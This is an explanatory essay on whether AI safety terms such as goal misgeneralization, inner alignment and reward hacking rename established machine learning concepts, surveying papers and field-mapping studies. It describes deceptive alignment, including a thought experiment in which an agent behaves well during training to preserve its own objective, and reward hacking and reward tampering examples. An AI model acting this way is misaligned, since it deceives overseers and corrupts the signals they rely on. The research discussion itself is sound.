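# Does AI safety research rename established machine learning concepts?

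## The charge, who makes it and how the fields came apart

AI safety is the study of how to identify and prevent unintended or dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Its boundaries are vague, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the term a "fuzzy catch-all". Part of the field developed outside university machine learning departments, with its own vocabulary. Critics say that much of this vocabulary renames problems other researchers had already studied. Defenders answer that the new terms separate failures that the old terms lumped together.

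Critics say that "goal misgeneralization", a term used in AI safety research, is just a new label for distribution shift. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a town where a yellow line on the pavement always leads to the customer's door, then sell it to a town where yellow lines lead to bus stops. The robot follows the line, steers around pedestrians and leaves the parcel at a bus stop. A machine learning researcher would call this a failure under distribution shift. Many AI safety researchers would call it goal misgeneralization, meaning that the robot stayed competent in the new town but pursued the wrong goal.

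To train a model, engineers run an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model scores well on a set of examples or practice runs. When the model is an agent that acts in the world, like the robot, the score often comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to the agent's behaviour. For example, it might give +1 for a parcel at the right door and −1 for a collision. The robot's reward function was correct, but in the training town, following the line and finding the door always earned the same score, so training didn't favour either one.

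The basic theory of machine learning assumes that every example is drawn independently and that the probability distribution of the training examples, $P_{train}$, is the same as that of the examples the model receives in use, $P_{use}$. This is called the IID assumption, for independent and identically distributed. Under this assumption, one can sometimes prove that a model with few errors on enough training examples will probably make few errors on new ones. Distribution shift means that $P_{train} \neq P_{use}$, so the proof no longer applies. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is how well the model performs under such a shift.

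AI safety researchers are familiar with all of this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, listed robustness to distributional shift among its five problems. According to *Distributional Shifts*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, AI safety writers have used this framework extensively, particularly for inner alignment, which is the match between the objective a trained model pursues and the objective its designers trained it on.

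### Three claims in one

People who make the charge usually mean three things at once: that the new term and the old one refer to the same phenomenon (sameness), that the people who use the new term did not cite the earlier work (neglect), and that the field suffered because researchers lost knowledge or redid what others had done (harm).

You can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A paper can introduce a new word for an old concept and still cite forty earlier papers on it, so that the concept is the same but the earlier work isn't neglected. A problem can be new even if its discoverers never read the closely related older literature. If the old methods turn out not to work on the new systems, ignoring them was discourteous but did little harm. And even a new term introduced with careful citations can do damage, because a student who searches for only one of two synonyms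 will miss the papers that use the other.

Each claim also needs different evidence. To test whether two terms mean the same thing, one compares their definitions and looks for a case that fits only one of them. If the delivery robot had met snow for the first time and driven into a wall, it would have failed under distribution shift, but nobody would call that goal misgeneralization. The newer term is therefore at least narrower, though it might still be useless. To test whether safety researchers neglect older work, one reads their reference lists. Harm is the hardest to establish, because someone has to point to a result that came late or a mistake that the older work would have prevented.

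### Critics inside the field and next door to it

The bluntest version of the charge comes from an insider, Stephen Casper. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), he wrote that the safety community's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed several paradigms". He suggested that one cause was advice he had often heard people in that community give junior researchers, which was to dive into projects rather than spend much time on the literature. In a later comment, he described the harm in one case as "generational confusion and insularity".

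Readers disagreed about the post. One reported the same pattern in work on learning human values from behaviour. Another saw it in forum writing about causality, and argued that if hundreds of researchers are working on your question and you have read none of them, your insight is probably not new. A third voted the post down because they thought reframing and reinventing were valuable in themselves. This reader disputed only the claim that renaming does harm, not the claims that the concepts are the same and that earlier work is neglected.

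One complaint from academic AI comes with checkable examples. It appears in *Alignment Gaps*, a post by an Ericsson researcher who works on formal methods (using logic to prove things about software) and admits to knowing machine learning less well. The post lists academic work that alignment papers overlooked on four topics, most of them from a March 2024 course on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The clearest case is AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue over a question and a human judges which gave the better information. Argumentation researchers had already spent some two decades on formal dialogue games, in which agents may assert, challenge, inquire or concede, protocol rules fix who may answer what, and a stated criterion decides the outcome. The debate preprint did not mention these games, and later researchers formalised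 debate with exactly this kind of tool.

So the neglect is real in this case, and the neglected tools did fit. It is less clear whether anyone lost much, since the post gives no example of a mistake that the older theory would have prevented. A commenter objected that parts of the complaint were like asking why a paper on human psychology did not cite one on mice. The author replied that nobody has to cite everything, but that researchers should run a quick search and, if they find something close, mention it, explain why it does not apply, or try it and show where it fails. That seems a fair standard, and some alignment work meets it. For example, the author praises a preprint on cooperative AI for surveying neighbouring work well.

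Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, also dispute the safety community's use of the term "mechanistic interpretability". They say the term often indicates a researcher's social circle more than their method.

### Safety engineers and the word "safety"

The engineers complain that AI researchers took an old name and attached it to something else, not that they gave an old subject a new name.

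System safety is the discipline behind much of the safety work on aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. In the vocabulary that Nancy Leveson's textbooks helped make standard, an accident is an event that causes a loss, such as a death or a wrecked building. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. For example, a train moving with its doors open is a hazard because it can lead to an accident in which a passenger falls out. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to the hazards. Reliability, which means meeting the specification, is a separate property from safety. A train that never starts is safe but unreliable, and a reliable machine can kill people if its specification is wrong.

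In *AI and safety*, a November 2018 message to a professional mailing list, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin examined one AI researcher's list of safety topics, which ranged from data poisoning (tampering with training data) and uninterpretable models to the control of superintelligent machines. He found no connection in the list to harm to people or damage to things or the environment, and wondered whether the AI people were actually talking about reliability. Engineers had been pointing out that confusion between safety and reliability for three decades. Ladkin was judging a short summary, and his complaint applies to some items more than others. Whether data poisoning is a hazard depends on what the poisoned model controls, but losing control of a superintelligence clearly implies harm, even if the list did not say so.

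In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) frame the complaint in terms of concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the way words about harm widen in meaning over time. A word creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. "Bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. It now also covers shunning a colleague (horizontal) and single or unintended acts (vertical).

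Fearnley and Habli start from the engineer's definition of safety, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The definition carries regulatory weight because international standards build on it, such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and its automotive offshoot ISO 26262. Fearnley and Habli argue that, compared with this definition, "safety" in AI has crept sideways to cover different kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk, and downwards to cover milder ones, including low mood and dependence on chatbots. They think the technology itself drove much of this, because older machines could not cause most of these harms.

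The claim about existential risk is open to doubt. Engineers already treat death as the central case of harm, so one could argue that human extinction differs in scale rather than in kind. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and autonomy, which goes beyond the traditional concern with physical harm.

They decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall. A wider concept leads risk assessors to consider more kinds of harm. It also requires anyone writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, to state which harms the argument covers. But it gives one word too many meanings. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers.

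If Fearnley and Habli are right, "safety" means different things in AI and in engineering, so the engineers' case does not support the claim of sameness. It could still support the claim of neglect, since a researcher who adopts the word but not the engineering discipline behind it may never ask what level of risk is acceptable, for which use and in what setting. Fearnley and Habli cite Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) as a call to continuously apply the lessons of safety science in AI development.

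Scholars disagree about how close AI safety is to ordinary safety engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and concluded that AI safety extends ordinary safety practice. They argue that work on controlling agents under constraints resembles control theory, and that work on robustness to noise resembles reliability engineering. But they searched two academic databases for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and left out forum posts. A search like that will find the part of the field closest to engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They also point out that such boundaries affect, among other things, who counts as an expert and who gets a hearing in public debate.

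### Ethics scholars and the counts

The academic field of AI ethics studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and automated decisions that nobody can appeal. Some of its scholars object to AI safety's priorities more than to its vocabulary. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that AI safety's definition of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people, which is classified as "bias" instead. Others want safety evaluation to cover a broader range of risks. Fearnley and Habli place Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* in a growing literature that does this.

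*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides the best map of the overlap between AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, the latter mostly from the websites of 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers. One of them sorted each paper by the risks its title and abstract discuss. Both fields work on uninterpretable models, bad benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and distribution shift. On distribution shift, safety papers tend to examine whether performance drops after the shift, and ethics papers whether fairness does. These look like two research questions about a shared problem, and calling either one a renaming of the other would be a stretch.

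Other problems had almost no counterpart on the ethics side, including tampering with an agent's reward signal, AI systems that improve themselves recursively, and mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself runs a search guided by its own objective. This answers the claim that AI safety is AI ethics under another name. It doesn't answer the machine learning critics, because a topic missing from ethics conferences may still have a long history in statistics or control theory. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when fields coexist without engaging, researchers in one may "rediscover" concepts from the other without citing them, but they do not document a case.

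In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the safety and ethics communities are. They filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, first by keyword and then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two such papers, they report a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that about five in six co-authorship links join people from the same community. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random.

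The gap between the fields is real, but they overlap more than the headline result suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in that network, 51% count as "mixed", although a single paper with a keyword from each list is enough to qualify. More importantly, the study measures only co-authorship, so it can miss researchers who read and cite each other for years without writing a paper together, as well as literature that co-authors both ignore. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citation because they regard citations as a noisy signal, and they state that their results do not show a complete lack of intellectual exchange.

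Silva and Oduro looked at venues instead. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, using a narrow definition of safety that excludes general work on robustness. Of the 2,182 safety papers they confirmed, 97.1% appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences and only 63 at the three ethics conferences. That share is close to what chance would produce. The ethics conferences published just 2.5% of all the papers, so about 97.5% of safety papers would have appeared elsewhere if they had been distributed at random.

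Silva and Oduro's data on vocabulary are more telling. Only 8.8% of the safety abstracts use the language of ethics. Of 254 papers that focus on race, three describe the harm in safety terms. Several of the others found that filters for toxic language, which would ordinarily count as a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English, but framed the finding as ethics. In these cases, the same harm might go by two names. The classification rules favoured classifying social bias as ethics, but Silva and Oduro coded vocabulary separately from field, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference in vocabulary.

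Separation between authors or venues would make it easy for researchers to neglect each other's work, but it is not evidence of renaming. All of these maps also omit forum posts, where much of the disputed vocabulary first spread.

### Forums and peer review

The Alignment Forum is a moderated website for alignment research that shares its posts with LessWrong. Researchers published there partly because no other venue suited their work. The community formed mainly outside universities, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

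Researchers also had positive reasons to publish on forums. A post goes up the day its author finishes it, while a conference paper waits months for reviews. Forums may also protect half-formed ideas, which Richard Ngo, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, thinks are harmed by early exposure to machine learning's way of thinking. Some researchers also fear that an insight into how models work will help others build more powerful ones, so they prefer a small audience that shares the worry. This last reason supports private circulation better than it supports forums, because anyone can read a public website.

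The case for peer review is that it can catch the renaming that critics allege. A reviewer who knows the older literature can insist that an author address it before publication, while on a forum any correction comes afterwards and depends on someone happening to supply it. Under Casper's post, for instance, a commenter pointed out that a new method for testing explanations of neural networks was closely related to academic work on causality. Even Ngo grants that machine learning researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be precise and to engage with the existing literature.

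Publishing on forums also leads machine learning researchers to overlook AI safety work. Posts rarely carry useful indexing data, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left them out of their map, and an academic who searches the usual databases will probably miss them too. A machine learning paper could therefore reinvent an idea from the Alignment Forum, just as a forum post could reinvent one from machine learning.

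Silva and Oduro count 34 safety papers at their ten conferences in 2020, 0.5% of everything published there. In 2025 they count 1,282, or 6.4%, which was more than the number of ethics papers. Most of this research now goes through ordinary peer review, so the norms of forum posting no longer excuse a thin reference list. But the papers are concentrated in a few topics. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers across the six years. Only 28 papers cover scheming and deception, controlling models that may be untrustworthy, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. These topics are among the most specific to AI safety, and presumably most of the writing on them still appears in preprints, company reports and forum posts, where nobody is required to ask for a related-work section.

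## Inner alignment and goal misgeneralization compared with distribution shift

The delivery robot that follows yellow lines to bus stops has failed under distribution shift. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original definition of inner alignment and the word "mesa-optimization". Under that definition, whether the robot also has an inner alignment problem depends on how it works internally.

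### Optimizers that training produces

Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer, because it searches for parameters that score well, and they call the scoring criterion the base objective. For the robot, the base objective is the reward it collects. The trained model may not search at all and may just apply rules that happened to score well, such as "stay on the yellow line". But training could also produce a model that predicts where several routes lead, compares them and picks the best. That model would be a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), and the criterion it uses to compare routes would be its mesa-objective.

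The designers don't specify the mesa-objective. Training selects whatever mesa-objective led to good scores on the training examples, and it may differ from the base objective on other inputs. Inner alignment is the problem of making these two objectives match, while outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers wanted.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a design that would work, but the cap itself runs no search.

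Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door, which in those mazes is equivalent to an alternative objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might still go to the doors, might navigate just as reliably to the red objects, or might fail to do anything sensible.

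Hubinger and colleagues were most worried about what they called deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective behaves well during training because doing so protects that objective. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update, represent what training is selecting for, and predict that the selection will end. In their thought experiment, an agent plays five rounds on a small grid. The base objective rewards reaching corner A, while the agent's mesa-objective counts visits to corner B. The training algorithm corrects the agent only after the first two rounds. If the agent heads for B straight away, training changes its objective and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

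### The case that nothing here is new

A critic can restate the door example without any of these terms. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defends the newer vocabulary but also sets out the standard framework. Two versions of a model, $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$, can both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Training may produce either one, depending on chance and on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training algorithm to learn some patterns more readily than others. If training produces the wrong one, the model does badly in use. The agent that seeks doors and the agent that seeks red things are two such versions.

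Machine learning also has more specific terms. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) call reliance on such features "shortcut learning". D'Amour and colleagues (2020) use "underspecification" for cases where many patterns explain the training data equally well, so the data can't determine which one a model learns.

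Hubinger and colleagues can't have been renaming terms from those two papers, which appeared a year after theirs. But research on training data that misrepresents the world is older than all three papers. Hubinger and colleagues also described the ambiguity as a common problem in machine learning, not as their own discovery, and compared it to the reason models fail to generalize.

Some alignment researchers make the reduction too. John Wentworth, in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), considers a trained policy (a rule for choosing actions) that behaves badly in use. If the policy was the best possible one by the training objective on the training data, the objective or the data was a poor guide to what the designers wanted. Otherwise, the training algorithm failed to optimize fully. So every supposed inner failure results from a bad objective,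 bad training data or imperfect optimization, whether or not the model contains an optimizer. Wentworth applies this to evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce. He classes birth control as an outer failure because it didn't exist in the ancestral environment, and masturbation as an inner failure because it did exist and a more thorough optimizer would have removed it.

One commenter replied that, on this definition, almost every failure after deployment becomes an outer failure, because no training environment matches the world exactly. A co-author of the 2019 paper added that outer alignment was meant to concern only the objective, not the training data. Wentworth then updated the post to say he now thought his opponents counted generalization errors as inner failures by definition. He restated his claim in their terms, saying that outer alignment, no generalization error and full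 optimization together guarantee an aligned system. Mesa-optimizers would then be a separate problem only if they exploited flaws in the training algorithm.

I think the restated argument is valid but less damaging than it looks. Its categories are broad enough to cover any failure of any trained system, and two failures in the same category may still need different fixes.

The dispute does show that researchers use the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment inconsistently. *Pop quiz*, a LessWrong post, describes giving two failure scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most called the first one outer misalignment and almost all called the second one inner misalignment, though the second was the first with more information. Alex Turner rejects the approach of writing a nearly perfect objective and then getting an AI to care only about that. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment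 Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarises his essay as arguing that each step contains an unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studied behaviour and set aside the question of internal search. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin. The reward function was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score in training.

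To separate this from mere incompetence, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did:

$$p_{agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{agt}(R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{dev}(d)$$

Here $p_{agt}(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory $\tau$ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over possible reward functions. $p_{dev}(\tau)$ is its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed policy $d$ that isn't optimizing anything. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and, on average, $p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau)$.

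In a small gridworld, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a policy was an agent. It was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got stuck. This calculation is intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun they counted how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end.

Only one of two follow-up experiments supports the critics. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, and more varied training data is the standard remedy for distribution shift.

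The other experiment supports the defenders. Since the coin had always been next to a wall, the agent might have learned to seek the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues therefore let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, assigned the highest value to positions just before the wall. The hypothesis that the agent's goal was to go right correctly predicted its behaviour in an environment it had never met, while "it fails under distribution shift" gives no specific prediction there. The goal hypothesis adds less to the older concept of shortcuts, because a researcher who studies them could have asked which feature the agent relied on and run the same test.

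Langosco and colleagues' paper is a poor example of safety research neglecting earlier machine learning research. They call goal misgeneralization a form of out-of-distribution failure, cite the work on shortcuts, spurious correlations and underspecification, and say that CoinRun is underspecified. They also say that they don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, because a model can pursue the wrong goal without running a search. The novelty they claim is their focus on competent failure, which they say no earlier academic work had singled out.

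Most of the renaming happened within alignment research. Earlier discussions used "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers", and an earlier version of the CoinRun paper used "objective robustness failure". Langosco and colleagues switched to "goal misgeneralization", a term Rohin Shah had proposed, partly so that one phenomenon wouldn't have two names. They also chose it over the language of mesa-optimization because it made the connection to out-of-distribution generalization clearer.

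### How far the term stretches

Shah and colleagues extended the concept of goal misgeneralization from reinforcement learning to any learning system. By their definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if it could still do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The model need not contain a search algorithm or any internal representation of a goal. They call goal misgeneralization a strict subset of generalization failures.

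In one of their examples, they prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown variables. In each problem, the computer asked for the values of the unknowns before it answered. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" It could do the sum, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

Their appendix also includes image classifiers. In one earlier experiment, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier then called any animal in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues say it can be interpreted as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow.

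The snow classifier example weakens the case for a separate term, because it is a textbook case of a spurious correlation and saying that the classifier has a goal adds little. Langosco and colleagues had warned that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in classifiers. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, goals correspond roughly to understanding the reward function, and capabilities to understanding how the environment works. The claim that the two concepts are the same is therefore close to true for classifiers, but "goal misgeneralization" describes something that "distribution shift" doesn't when an agent can steer around obstacles towards the wrong place.

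### Predictions and remedies

The term "goal misgeneralization" helps indicate how bad a failure could get. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot, kept collecting penalties and did far worse than if it had moved randomly. A measured drop in performance wouldn't by itself show which kind of failure had occurred, or how much worse the failure would become if the agent were more capable.

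The distinction might also affect which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. Better predictions should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the scoring component is biased, better predictions could make goal misgeneralization worse, since the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Methods that usually improve generalization could therefore be useless or harmful.

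So far, though, the same remedies often work for both. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Ordinary training maximizes average reward. They proved that if the levels in which "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" come apart are rare enough, a policy that always goes to the corner can still count as nearly optimal. Their alternative uses regret:

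$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Regret is the difference between the highest expected reward any policy could get on level $\theta$ and the expected reward of the policy $\pi$. An adversary repeatedly chooses levels with high regret, and the policy learns to keep its worst-case regret small. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is not where the mouse goes, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels.

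Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy which nearly minimizes worst-case regret will be nearly optimal under any shift within the available levels, provided that the reward signal is reliable there. In experiments, regret-based methods did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. Researchers had been promoting these methods since 2020 to improve *capability* generalization, so addressing goal misgeneralization did not require a new method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is a reward function rather than a policy.

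*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar result for agents that set their own targets. It accepts that separating goals from capabilities is a sensible way to describe behaviour, but argues that teaching an agent to reject targets it can't reach reduces both kinds of failure.

Deceptive alignment is harder to treat this way. Placing coins randomly helps because it produces training examples that distinguish the two goals. A deceptive model would also behave well on those examples, because it behaves well whenever it predicts that training would otherwise correct it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that extra training might teach such a model more about the base objective without making the model adopt it. A critic can still call the end of training a distribution shift, since the model can detect that end only if something in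 its input changes. But that label no longer implies that the usual remedy of adding training examples would work.

Some misbehaviour doesn't require distribution shift. Langosco and colleagues note that mesa-optimization might lead to deception or power-seeking on the training distribution. A mesa-optimizer might also pursue the correct objective by unacceptable means, as when a forecasting system makes self-fulfilling prophecies. The term "distribution shift" doesn't cover either case, although "reward misspecification" may cover the second.

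### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Ngo and colleagues called it an open question how far neural networks without a built-in model of their environment plan towards goals. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) report such planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained simple classifiers to read the agent's intended moves from its internal activity, and saw plans form forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When they edited these plans inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

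In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of the algorithm. The network stores planned moves in particular channels, extends these paths square by square, and prunes those that run into obstacles. Erasing the information stored in 59 of these channels reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels.

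This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues described, since nobody programmed the planning algorithm. The Sokoban network, though, plans towards the goal its designers intended. The CoinRun agent did pursue the wrong goal, but nobody has shown that it ran a search. Neither experiment demonstrates the original worry, which was a learned search for the wrong objective.

The evidence for planning in language models is more mixed. Much of it comes from rhyming couplets, where a model might choose the final rhyme early (forward planning) and then pick words that lead up to it (backward planning). *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that models in the Qwen-3 family plan forwards but not backwards when they complete couplets. Finding information about a future rhyme inside a model doesn't prove that the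 model uses it, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which replaces part of the model's internal state with the state from a run heading for a different rhyme and checks whether the output changes to match. Passing this test would show only that a model plans a line of verse, which falls well short of pursuing an objective across many situations.

CoinRun now also has language-model versions. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every multiple-choice training question was A, and the model learned to choose answers by position.

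In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A only. The model came to behave like Alice, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

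A loss of ability can't explain that result, but a refusal isn't obviously the pursuit of a wrong goal either. A variant that showed the same pattern is more convincing. Instead of refusing, each character gave the letter *after* the correct one, which takes as much knowledge as answering correctly. But Barzdukas and colleagues put the behaviour there themselves, much as one plants a backdoor, and they say natural failures may look quite different.

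Some researchers now use "goal misgeneralization" more loosely. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on something narrow, such as harmful advice, makes it misbehave broadly. The two are similar, but CoinRun was interesting because the agent received correct feedback, which a model trained on harmful advice does not.

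### Whether to translate

Ngo and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper partly to connect alignment arguments to machine learning. They complained that earlier writing on the risks of deep learning was very informal and had "little engagement with the deep learning literature", and they cited one of Ngo's earlier works as an example. The charge that this earlier writing neglected machine learning research therefore has support from someone who contributed to it.

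By 2026, Ngo had come to see this sort of translation as largely a mistake. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he writes that he now values the 2022 paper much less and that alignment researchers should have paid less attention to machine learning's concepts. He thinks the term "goal misgeneralization" made people more confused. It implies that there is a correct way to generalize from the training data, but Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that "correct generalization" isn't well defined. He is less sure about Owain Evans's term "out-of-context reasoning", because putting that idea in machine learning terms seems to have helped Evans and others do interesting experiments.

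Ngo is right that the training mazes alone don't determine whether the agent should seek doors or red things. But this is very close to what D'Amour and colleagues meant by underspecification, so it is an odd reason to keep the two vocabularies separate. His better example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and the situation it is in. He says this concept made little sense in the classic machine learning framework, which later absorbed it because it described language models well.

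A recent research agenda takes the opposite approach and treats many safety failures as misgeneralization under distribution shift. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter might later find a vase there. Its training did not cover whether breaking the vase matters, so it should detect that the situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. On this view, even deceptive alignment involves a distribution shift, from operating under supervision to operating without it. The agenda keeps the language of goals as a complement, because a system that tries to be safe and fails is different from one that doesn't try.

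Researchers working on this agenda tested the idea on CoinRun and the maze game. Sophisticated methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs were ineffective at spotting goal misgeneralization. A simple rule worked better, in which the agent asks for help after spending a while on a level without solving it.

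## Reward hacking compared with reward misspecification and incentive theory

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward function is correct, whereas reward hacking usually starts from a flawed one. Suppose a delivery robot earns a point each time it sets a parcel down at the right door. It could earn far more points by repeatedly picking up and setting down the same parcel than by delivering new ones. A critic would say that "reward hacking" is just a newer name for reward misspecification, in which the reward function fails to capture what its designer wanted.

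I think misspecification is better understood as the cause and hacking as the effect. The robot's reward function was misspecified before the robot moved. It would be just as misspecified for a robot that couldn't lift a parcel off the ground, but that robot would deliver its parcels. Hacking occurs when optimization exploits the flaw, which doesn't always happen. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed reward functions for nine settings. Optimizing them led to hacking in five.

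### How the term reached machine learning

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, presented reward hacking to machine learning readers through a fictional robot that cleans offices. The robot may close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make new messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up. The paper doesn't separate cause from effect, because it classes reward hacking as one of two mechanisms that make it easy to write a wrong objective function, but also calls the agent's tricks "reward hacks". The critics' claim that reward hacking is the same as reward misspecification therefore has some basis in the paper.

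Amodei and colleagues also anticipated the objection that each case is just one designer's mistake, and that the remedy is to write a better objective. They replied that the mistakes have general causes, and listed six:

- The agent may perceive only part of what its reward is supposed to depend on.
- The more complicated the system, the more likely it is to contain an exploitable bug.
- A learned reward function may give absurdly high scores to strange inputs.
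- A measure that normally tracks success may stop doing so under strong optimization. For example, a robot that earns reward for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain.
- The objective may feed on itself, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular.
- Some physical device has to compute the reward, and the agent may tamper with it.

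"Misspecification" doesn't fit tampering well, because the rule for scoring a board game can be correct and still be useless if the agent alters the sensor that counts the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) therefore divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where the reward function gives high reward to bad behaviour, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider this division somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering if the agent's recorded situation included the effects of tampering.

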